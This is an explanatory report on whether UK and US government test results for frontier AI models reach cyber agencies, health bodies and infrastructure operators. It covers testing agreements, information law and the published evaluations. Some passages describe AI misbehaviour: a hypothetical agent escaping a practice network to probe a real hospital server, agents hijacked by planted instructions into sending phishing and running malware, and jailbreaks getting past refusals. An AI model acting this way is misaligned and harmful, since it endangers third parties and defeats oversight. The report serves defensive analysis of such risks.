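# Do Government AI Test Results Reach Cyber Agencies, Biosecurity Bodies and Infrastructure Operators?

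## Who tests AI models for governments, and who else would need the results?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable current AI models, usually called frontier models. Their staff measure, among other things, how well a model can break into computer networks and how much it would help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, which takes place before the model is released to the public. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards, or none, which lets testers see what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards.

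The institute that tests a model and the company that built it both learn the result. The people who run hospital networks and waterworks, or who would manage an outbreak, work elsewhere, in cyber agencies, health bodies and utility companies. They can use the result only if someone passes it on.

### The two institutes

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute says on its home page that it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the leading models, and that its tasks include sharing findings with allies.

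The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The press release, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, focused on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and dropped bias and freedom of speech. Transformer also cited a Politico report that the institute had replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public safe and secure in its reasons for evaluating models. That edit may affect who gets the results more than the new name does, because public accountability more or less requires publication, while an institute can keep people safe by sharing results privately with a few of them.

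The American body grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed its first testing agreements, which gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, which the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its full title. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National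 Security Testing*.

The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"; The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) gives its number as 14434. According to a Space.com article, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, the order also directs agencies not to acknowledge the change of terms in their external communications, which would explain why nobody seems to have announced the centre's new name. The name was in the press by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The earliest dated official document to use it appears to be NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident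 Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance of 16 October that the centre wrote with two cyber agencies. The change therefore probably came within about two weeks of the order. That the order caused it is an inference, but a fairly safe one. The order keeps the government's existing definition of AI, so the technology is the same, and nearly all of the centre's record still carries the name CAISI.

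Neither institute can block a release, and developers hand over their models by agreement. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told The Times in early 2025 that a law would make the voluntary agreements mandatory, as Transformer reported. Even that law would have required companies only to submit to tests, not to pass them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and coordination with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, but it lists no authority over releases. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without a statute, a commerce secretary can remake the centre by announcement, as Lutnick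 did.

Institutes that need a company's consent to test its models also have a reason to keep the results confidential. If an institute shared them freely, the company might be slower to provide its next model.

The US centre is small, too. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and said it had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA had earlier relayed a report by The Information, also based on unnamed officials, that Lutnick had invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. If that report is right, one senior cyber official is already well placed to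 see the findings, though that would not mean a power company is.

### Four kinds of finding

A finding is anything an institute learns from a test: a capability level, a weakness in safeguards, a specific software flaw, or unexpected behaviour. Different people can act on each kind of finding, as the hypothetical examples below illustrate.

Suppose testers place an unreleased model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for measuring attacks. The model takes over the whole network in eight out of ten attempts, compared with one out of ten for last year's best model. This result shows how capable the model is, but it doesn't identify a flaw that anyone could patch. A national cyber agency could still use it to press organisations to install security updates in days instead of weeks, and a hospital group could fund offline backups sooner. The result alone would give an attacker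 little help, but it would reveal something about a product the developer hasn't launched yet.

A safeguard weakness is harder to share. Say a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, but answers once testers break the request into twenty innocuous-looking laboratory questions. The developer would have to fix that, but a health agency would still want to know that the refusals are weaker than they look, because its own threat estimate may rely on them. It doesn't need the twenty questions, which could be misused until the developer fixes the weakness.

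With a specific software flaw, the positions are nearly reversed. A model under test might discover an unknown flaw in the remote-access product that engineers at a dozen water companies use to reach their pumps. The AI developer can't fix the product because it didn't write it. The vendor has to produce a patch, a cyber agency can coordinate the timing and warn customers, and the water companies have to install the patch or disconnect the product until it arrives. In the US, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) orders a clearinghouse to coordinate such work with industry.

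The last kind is unexpected behaviour. For example, an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) might be instructed to attack a practice network, but find a way out and start probing a real hospital's server. The hospital would need to know within hours, so that its staff could search their logs and close any access the agent had opened. Other testers would also need to know, in case their practice networks have the same gap. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. They recommend ten voluntary practices for handling one, and the last three cover telling the affected parties, the government and the public.

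One test can produce several kinds of result. The agent's escape is also evidence of its capability level, and if it escaped through a flaw in commercial software, the testers have that flaw to report too.

### The defenders

Britain's main cyber defender is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. It advises public bodies and companies and helps manage serious attacks. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) prepares for and responds to outbreaks and other health threats.

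In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and advises owners of critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps secure military and classified systems. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention track and fight outbreaks, and the National Institutes of Health fund and carry out medical research.

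The operators of power grids, water systems, hospitals and communications networks would also need the results. Many are private companies, and some are very small. The United States has tens of thousands of water utilities, too many for any agency to call individually. An agency can instead reach operators through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a membership body through which firms in one sector exchange threat information. Electricity, water and health care each have one.

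A large agency has staff with security clearances and people who can interpret a cyber-range score, but a rural water utility may have one person who looks after the computers along with other duties. That person can act on an instruction such as "disconnect this product by Friday" but can do little with a test result such as "the model completed eight runs out of ten." Passing a finding on therefore often means rewriting it, and someone must be assigned to do that.

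### Four routes

The most direct route for test results is back to the model's developer. In the US, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) records that both companies published accounts of security improvements they had made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations, carried out in partnership with AISI. This route may be enough for a safeguard weakness, but the developer is the wrong recipient for a finding about the vulnerability in the water companies' software.

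The institute can also share a finding with other parts of government, such as a cyber agency, a health agency or a ministry. CAISI chairs a group of agencies for this sort of contact, the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), and evaluators from elsewhere in government may join its tests. An agency's participation in a test is good evidence that its experts saw something, but not that they told the part of the agency that advises hospitals.

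An institute or agency can share a finding outside government through a restricted briefing, in which selected people in a sector receive it on condition that they do not pass it on freely. It might call an ISAC's analysts, or invite the security chiefs of the largest power companies to a closed meeting. However, CAISI's newer agreements allow testing in classified environments, and operators who lack clearance cannot receive results from those tests until an official declassifies them or writes a version without the secret parts.

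Published test results are available to everyone, including attackers. The institute may issue a report, or the developer may summarise the tests in a system card, the document it publishes alongside a model. The Associated Press wrote that the American centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list of publications includes both an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August 2026, and the October guidance on incidents. That guidance draws partly on the centre's experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It therefore shares general lessons from testing rather than results for a particular model.

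### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cyber defenders already use a convention for restricted sharing, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains it. The sender marks each piece of information with one of five labels, which sets how far the recipient may pass it on.

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the individuals who received it |
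| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, though not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so any reader may forward it, subject to copyright. The invented flaw in the remote-access product would start with a stricter label. A cyber agency might brief the vendor's engineers under RED while they write the patch. A firm that manages computers for several water companies could warn those clients under AMBER, and the sector's ISAC could circulate the warning to its members under GREEN. A recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender.

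The protocol is a convention that relies on trust, unlike official secrecy, which criminal law enforces. It does not release an institute from a promise of confidentiality to a developer. The label applies only after the institute has decided that it may share information.

### Open-weight lag

Defenders need test results quickly because they have limited time to prepare before a capability appears in a model that anyone can download. A company that keeps its model closed runs it on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and repair safeguards. An open-weight model's weights (the numbers produced by training) are public, so anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed frontier model and in an open-weight one. The AI Security Institute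 recently estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyber skills. During that time, defenders can prepare while most attackers can reach the capability only through a company's controls. Suppose an institute tests a model in January, the developer releases it in March, and an open-weight model catches up in August. A hospital group that hears of the result in January has seven months to prepare. If it first reads of the result in the system card at the March release, it has five months, and if it hears in June, it has two. It may have less time than this, because a determined attacker may get round the closed model's safeguards well before August.

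The evidence on who was told what, and when, varies in quality. Some comes from official documents and some from unnamed officials in news reports. For much of the rest, there is no public record. The lack of a record is weak evidence either way, because a restricted briefing that goes to plan leaves little for an outsider to find. For which of the four routes is there documented evidence that a finding reached a defender who could use it in time?

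## What do the testing agreements say about sharing the results?

The British government has published memoranda with three AI developers, and none contains a rule on who may receive a test result. The US government has published only announcements of its agreements, and officials later took one of those down. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either government's testing institute has promised a developer to keep findings to itself. Whatever the agreements contain, information law makes it harder to give infrastructure operators the warning they might most want, one about a particular model before its release.

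### The British memoranda

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, but usually neither can enforce it in court. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), agreed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December.

Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns public services, science and the economy. Only one item covers testing, and under it Anthropic and AISI continue a research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and work together to reduce those risks. The item does not mention test results, who may see them or how long anyone must keep them confidential.

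DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) goes a little further. Its section on technical information exchange lists possible activities, including a new programme for sharing technical information and "partnering to deepen knowledge across government around evolving model capabilities and risks". Of everything in the three memoranda, this second item comes closest to providing for onward transmission, the passing of a finding beyond the institute and the developer. It is only a possibility, because the list begins with "may include". The section names no cyber or health agency, and the two sides could satisfy it with a general seminar on what models can do instead of the results for an unreleased model.

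Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company gives AISI priority technical access to its frontier models. The two also exchange technical information about capabilities and their effects, including signs of accelerating progress and emerging security risks. Separately, Google DeepMind will work with the government on using AI for national cyber resilience, which includes finding and fixing threats "at scale". That clause doesn't oblige AISI to pass anything on, even a relevant finding such as weak control software in waterworks. The memorandum's only clause on handling data requires compliance with privacy law and a separate agreement before anyone processes personal data, which wouldn't include a cyber-range score.

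All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which means they leave any such contract between the parties intact. Lawyers use the phrase routinely, so it doesn't prove that a contract exists. But a separate nondisclosure agreement is likely, because a company would be taking an unusual risk if it handed over an unreleased model, perhaps with the safeguards off, without written confidentiality terms. Any such agreement would govern what AISI can tell a hospital or a water company, but the government hasn't published one.

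None of the memoranda gives a company the right to read or correct a draft report before publication, and none names an official who must approve one. Google DeepMind's post *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that the company will share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI, and that the two will produce "joint reports and publications" for the research community. Google DeepMind would see drafts of the reports it co-wrote. However, the post lists joint work on research such as monitoring a model's reasoning, and does not say whether the same arrangement applies when AISI tests a model before release.

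### The American agreements

NIST announced that the August 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI would allow joint research on evaluating models and reducing their risks. It said the US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement did not mention other US agencies, infrastructure operators or classified testing.

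CAISI has since renegotiated both memoranda. When it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, NIST said that the earlier agreements now reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson called the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships "ongoing" and said that they "reflect updated MOUs". Neither the old text nor the new one is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the confidentiality terms are looser, tighter or unchanged.

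The May announcement said more about the rest of government than the 2024 one had. According to NIST, the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary improvements to products and "a clear understanding in government" of what AI can do. They also allow classified testing. NIST wrote that evaluators from other agencies may join the tests and regularly provide feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. That describes experts giving their views to CAISI, without any promise that CAISI sends results back to their agencies.

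The announcement was later removed from NIST's website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while the administration completed an executive order, and had also asked the centre to halt its public reports. The wording survives in a stored copy of the page, and MeriTalk, a government technology publication, quoted parts of it at the time. Removing a press release doesn't cancel the agreements it describes, and the Journal's sources said CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies.

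Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a separate set of terms under which developers may give the government early access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. That access would be subject to "appropriate confidentiality" and to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". A limit on use could matter as much as a limit on disclosure. If officials may use what they learn only to decide whether a model passes the threshold, warning a power company might count as a prohibited use. The order doesn't define either limit, and there is no public information on how the new terms fit with CAISI's existing agreements.

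### Exchange between the two institutes

The UK institute, AISI, has shared test results with the US institute at least once. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum on testing advanced models together. The Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes plans to share information, cooperate closely and exchange staff. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. In a blog post quoted by MeriTalk, Anthropic wrote that AISI had shared its results with the US institute under a memorandum "made possible by the partnership" between the two.

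The US institute didn't sign its own agreement with Anthropic until August, so in June it was learning about the company's model through the UK's AISI. Anthropic knew about the transfer and was willing to publicise it. Its statement is good evidence that the testers shared results with each other, but it doesn't cover what the results contained, whether AISI sent everything, or whether anyone at the US institute showed them to a cyber or health agency.

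The two governments have since renewed the arrangement in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a wider technology agreement with Britain. They undertook to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI by working on measurement and standards, improving their understanding of the most advanced capabilities, and exchanging staff. The passage doesn't mention exchanging test results, though the institutes could hardly improve their shared understanding without discussing some. Britain's later memorandum with Australia is more direct about sharing information. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information on emerging AI capabilities and risks, as well as good practice in testing.

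This kind of exchange can bring a finding closer to defenders in a second country, but it also adds a second government's conditions on sharing. If AISI sends CAISI a result in confidence, CAISI will probably have to ask AISI, and perhaps the developer too, before it tells an American utility.

### What the law forbids, and what it only allows

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person, which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The name and launch date of an unreleased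 model would very likely qualify, and a confidentiality clause in a testing agreement would supply the assurance.

It is less clear whether Exemption 4 covers a test score. The developer supplied the model, but government staff ran the test and produced the score, so the government arguably didn't obtain the score from anyone. Courts have generally refused to apply the exemption to information that an agency generated itself, unless releasing it would reveal something a company had supplied. A developer would reply that a score reveals how good its secret product is. Both arguments are reasonable, and it is uncertain how a court would treat an AI evaluation.

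FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but don't forbid its release, and they don't cover information that an official volunteers, for example by telephone. The main statute governing such disclosures is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The employee faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. Prosecutions are rare, but officials are personally at risk and may well decide that it is safer to say nothing. A company that hears of a planned disclosure can also ask a court to stop it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979).

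Agencies generally read the Act as allowing them to share such information with another agency that needs it for official work. CAISI could therefore tell CISA about a model more easily than it could tell a privately owned water company. However, any promise CAISI has made in an agreement could limit what it shares even with other agencies.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has three exemptions that matter here:

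- Section 41 covers information that a public body obtained from someone else, where releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and anything whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Officials must weigh that harm against the public interest in release.
- Section 23 covers information that came from, or relates to, listed security bodies. It requires no such weighing.

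Britain has the same difficulty with scores. AISI produces a score itself rather than obtaining it from the developer, so section 41 may not cover it, but section 43 doesn't depend on where information came from. Section 23 has a larger effect on what outsiders can learn. The bodies it lists include GCHQ, which contains the NCSC, the country's main cyber defender. If someone asks AISI's parent department which findings it sent to the NCSC, the department may therefore refuse even to confirm that it holds an answer. British freedom of information law is thus a poor way to find out whether AISI's results reach the NCSC, because a refusal under section 23 wouldn't show whether AISI had sent any.

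The British act also governs requests rather than voluntary warnings. An official who volunteers a developer's secret is instead subject to the ordinary law of confidence. Courts generally protect confidential information that someone received in circumstances that imposed a duty of confidence. The duty gives way when a stronger public interest requires disclosure, and the choice of recipient matters. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist had examined a dangerous patient for the patient's own lawyers, and sent his report to the secure hospital and the Home Office without consent. The Court of Appeal held that he was justified because those recipients were responsible for public safety, though he could not have sold the report to a newspaper. The case concerned a medical report rather than an AI test result, but its reasoning supports a private warning to people who can act on it.

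### May an institute warn a water company?

Suppose an institute tests an unreleased model, and in six runs out of ten the model takes over a simulated control system of the kind many water companies use to run pumps and dose chlorine. An official wants to call one of those companies and name the model. The law treats that warning as several separate facts.

| Part of the warning | Where it came from | Likely obstacle if the developer hasn't consented |
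|---|---|---|
| The names of the developer and the model | The developer | The duty of confidence in Britain; the Trade Secrets Act in the US |
| The planned release date | The developer | The same |
| Success in six runs out of ten | The institute's own test | Any limit in the agreement; the developer may claim that the score reveals a trade secret |
| The type of control system | The institute's own test | Little commercial objection, but a risk of helping attackers |
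| "Disconnect remote access by Friday" | The institute or a cyber agency | Hardly any |

The simplest way for a government tester to share results is to ask the developer for permission. If the developer agrees, the commercial objections no longer apply. A developer that has just learned that its model can attack waterworks has some reason to want them prepared, but it also has reasons to hesitate, such as a coming launch, nervous investors or the fear that the water company will leak the results.

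An American official probably shouldn't name the model without the company's consent. The company disclosed the model's name and existence in confidence, and no published rule authorises CAISI to share them with an operator. A British official would have a better argument, since a court might accept that a limited warning served the public interest. But the official would be raising that argument in defence after a complaint, and officials seldom like to rely on such a defence.

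The official could still leave the name out. A warning such as "A frontier model now in testing can take over control systems of your type; disconnect remote access by Friday" would give the water company nearly everything it can use. Only a few companies build such models, so the recipient might guess which one it is, but a guess would harm the developer much less than a disclosure. A warning without the name should be lawful in both countries unless a binding agreement forbids it or the result is classified. Those are substantial conditions, since the agreements aren't public and CAISI's now allow classified testing.

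If the model broke in through a specific flaw in the control software, however, the AI developer has little commercial claim to keep that flaw secret, because it is in another company's product. The institute could report the flaw to the software's vendor without mentioning an AI model, and the water companies would receive a patch. But they wouldn't learn that an AI model had found the flaw and might find others.

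### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The main attempt to obtain sharing terms through information law concerns the framework that Executive Order 14409 called for, under which the US government reviews models before release. The White House had a version ready in early August 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish it, and that only a select group of companies that might take part would know the details. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the outlet that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark used to test the models but none to hide how the programme works.

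On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) and matching requests to three other agencies. It asked for the framework's text, the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, answered on 17 August that limited resources would keep it from replying within 20 days.

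The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names that office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its lawyers stressed that they wanted only the unclassified rules, not classified benchmarks or thresholds. They cited a White House official who had reportedly told Axios in August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that information about the process becomes outdated with each new model, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

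The Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a first batch of records within two weeks, but nearly all of the 132 pages were redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them beyond the names of two participants in the discussions: Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on 2 November. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the government's letter more fully. By then the group had narrowed its request, and the government responded in the letter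 on behalf of all four defendants. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full.

One of the 30 documents is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government offered as its record on legal authority. The remaining 28 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. They identify "trusted partners", outside organisations that the government had cleared to use a model before its release.

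Those 28 messages are the most useful part of the index. If Bot Mutiny has described them correctly, they show that the government repeatedly approved outsiders for early access. Access to a model isn't the same as a test result, but it lets a defender run its own tests. The government withheld the names partly under Exemption 4, treating them as the AI developers' business information because it said it had derived the list of partners from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. The public therefore can't check whether a hospital group or a water utility is among them. Selection from customer lists would also tend to favour organisations that already buy from the large AI companies, which a rural utility may not do.

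The government's decision to withhold the framework itself looks more open to challenge. The government relied on Exemption 1, which protects only properly classified information, and its letter warned of "grave damage to national security". But three months earlier, the White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it since then, which the rules allow under certain conditions even after a request, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

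The government also relied on Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told The Daily Signal that the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the order have no executive privilege. The protection for deliberations normally ends once an agency adopts a final policy, so it matters whether the framework is finished, as the White House announced, or still a draft, as its defenders suggested. Even if it is finished, the government could argue that it is protected as a presidential communication, since that protection can extend to final documents.

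Even if an exemption applies, an agency must release any parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A federal court restated this rule in an opinion published by U.S. Courts. The government maintained that none of the 60 pages contains anything it could reasonably separate and release. That is a strong claim for a document that sets out how companies join a voluntary programme. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim as of 6 November.

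If Protect Democracy wins its lawsuit, the public might learn how the government picks the organisations that see a model early, but not what CAISI has promised the developers whose models it tests. The suit names Commerce's export-control bureau but not NIST, which houses CAISI, and the group asked for the framework rather than the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Getting the memoranda would take a separate request, which NIST could refuse under Exemption 4.

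## What have the institutes published, and could a defender act on it?

AISI has published test results on leading American models by name, nearly always after their release, and some of its posts end with general security advice. CAISI's agreements are with American AI companies, but its own full reports appear to be almost entirely about Chinese models. Defenders can use some of this material to argue for funding or choose a supplier, but seldom to decide which machine to fix first.

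### The first reports

AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024. It had tested leading models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards, but it did not name the models. A cyber agency could still learn roughly what AI could do that spring, but a hospital deciding whether to let staff use a particular chatbot could not tell whether the results applied to that chatbot.

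By the end of the year, AISI and its American counterpart were naming the models they had tested. They published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The institutes had tested both models before release, but the reports gave the public no advance warning because Anthropic had launched its model in October and OpenAI had launched o1 in early December. These appear to be the only full reports on a partner's model that the American centre has published under any of its names.

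### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The centre's first large report under the name CAISI, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In a simulated environment, testers planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow these instructions, and the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

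A defender could act on that. A hospital planning an assistant to sort its incoming email could choose a different model, or keep the assistant away from anything important. But the advice concerns the hospital's own purchases and doesn't help it prepare for an attacker who uses AI. The announcement was also partly promotional. In it, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report made clear "that American AI dominates".

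CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's earlier V3.1. On 1 May 2026 CAISI published its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimating that the open-weight model was about eight months behind the leading American models.

That estimate comes from a method used in educational testing. CAISI treated each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the model succeeds with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the test results, then compared the trend in the best Chinese models with that in the best American ones. It gave equal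 weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Cyber skills therefore account for only a fifth of the weighting behind CAISI's eight-month figure. AISI's July estimate of the lag in cyber skills alone was shorter, at four to seven months, based on tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. A hospital group that planned around CAISI's figure might overestimate how much time it has.

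In July the two institutes also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI's list of posts dates the assessment to 23 July, so defenders had it a few days before anyone could download the model. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On a separate set of 41 tasks, the leading American models produced full exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) in 20, while Kimi K3 produced none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

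Including the later entry on GLM-5.3, CAISI has released five publications on individual models, all of them Chinese. When Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House in June to ask that CAISI be allowed to keep publishing, he cited two evaluations, both of DeepSeek models (Budd, 2026).

This pattern has fairly ordinary explanations. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. CAISI can also test an open-weight model on its own hardware without the developer's cooperation, and it owes the developer no confidentiality. It needs both consent and access for an American company's unreleased model. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that officials suppressed reports on American models, though in June 2026 they reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing.

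These reports include American models for comparison. On CAISI's benchmark of 285 difficult cyber challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and China's DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%. CAISI published the GPT-5.5 figure in its report on the DeepSeek model, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

### More than 40 evaluations

In May 2026, NIST counted 40-odd completed evaluations, but by then the centre had published five full reports on models. It wrote two jointly with AISI in 2024 and three on its own about Chinese models.

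Five full reports from forty evaluations would be about one in eight, but that probably overstates the share. NIST gave the figure of forty straight after describing CAISI's agreements with developers. If it counted only evaluations under those agreements, the reports on Chinese models should be excluded, leaving two full reports, both from 2024. But NIST did not define an evaluation. It might count two versions of one model separately, or include a narrow check of a single safeguard, and nobody would expect a full report on each.

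Traces of some of the others appear in system cards. The rest may have left no public trace, especially if the developer never released the model.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's broadest publication is the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls it a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers.

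DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the main results of AISI's report. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards grew from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they still found weaknesses in every system they tested. The report also has results on biology and chemistry. DSIT added that AISI did not intend the report to make policy recommendations.

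The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. That rate was probably the most useful number for a defender. A power company, for example, could use it in a five-year security plan.

The number soon went out of date. In February 2026 AISI estimated internally that the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the older rate. AISI appears to have first published the new estimate in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and by then two newer models had exceeded it. For about three months, then, a company relying on the published record was planning with a figure that AISI had already revised. It isn't clear from the post whether AISI told anyone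 in government sooner.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were the two models that broke the trend. AISI's evaluations of them are the most detailed public results from either institute on what a partner's model could do to a network.

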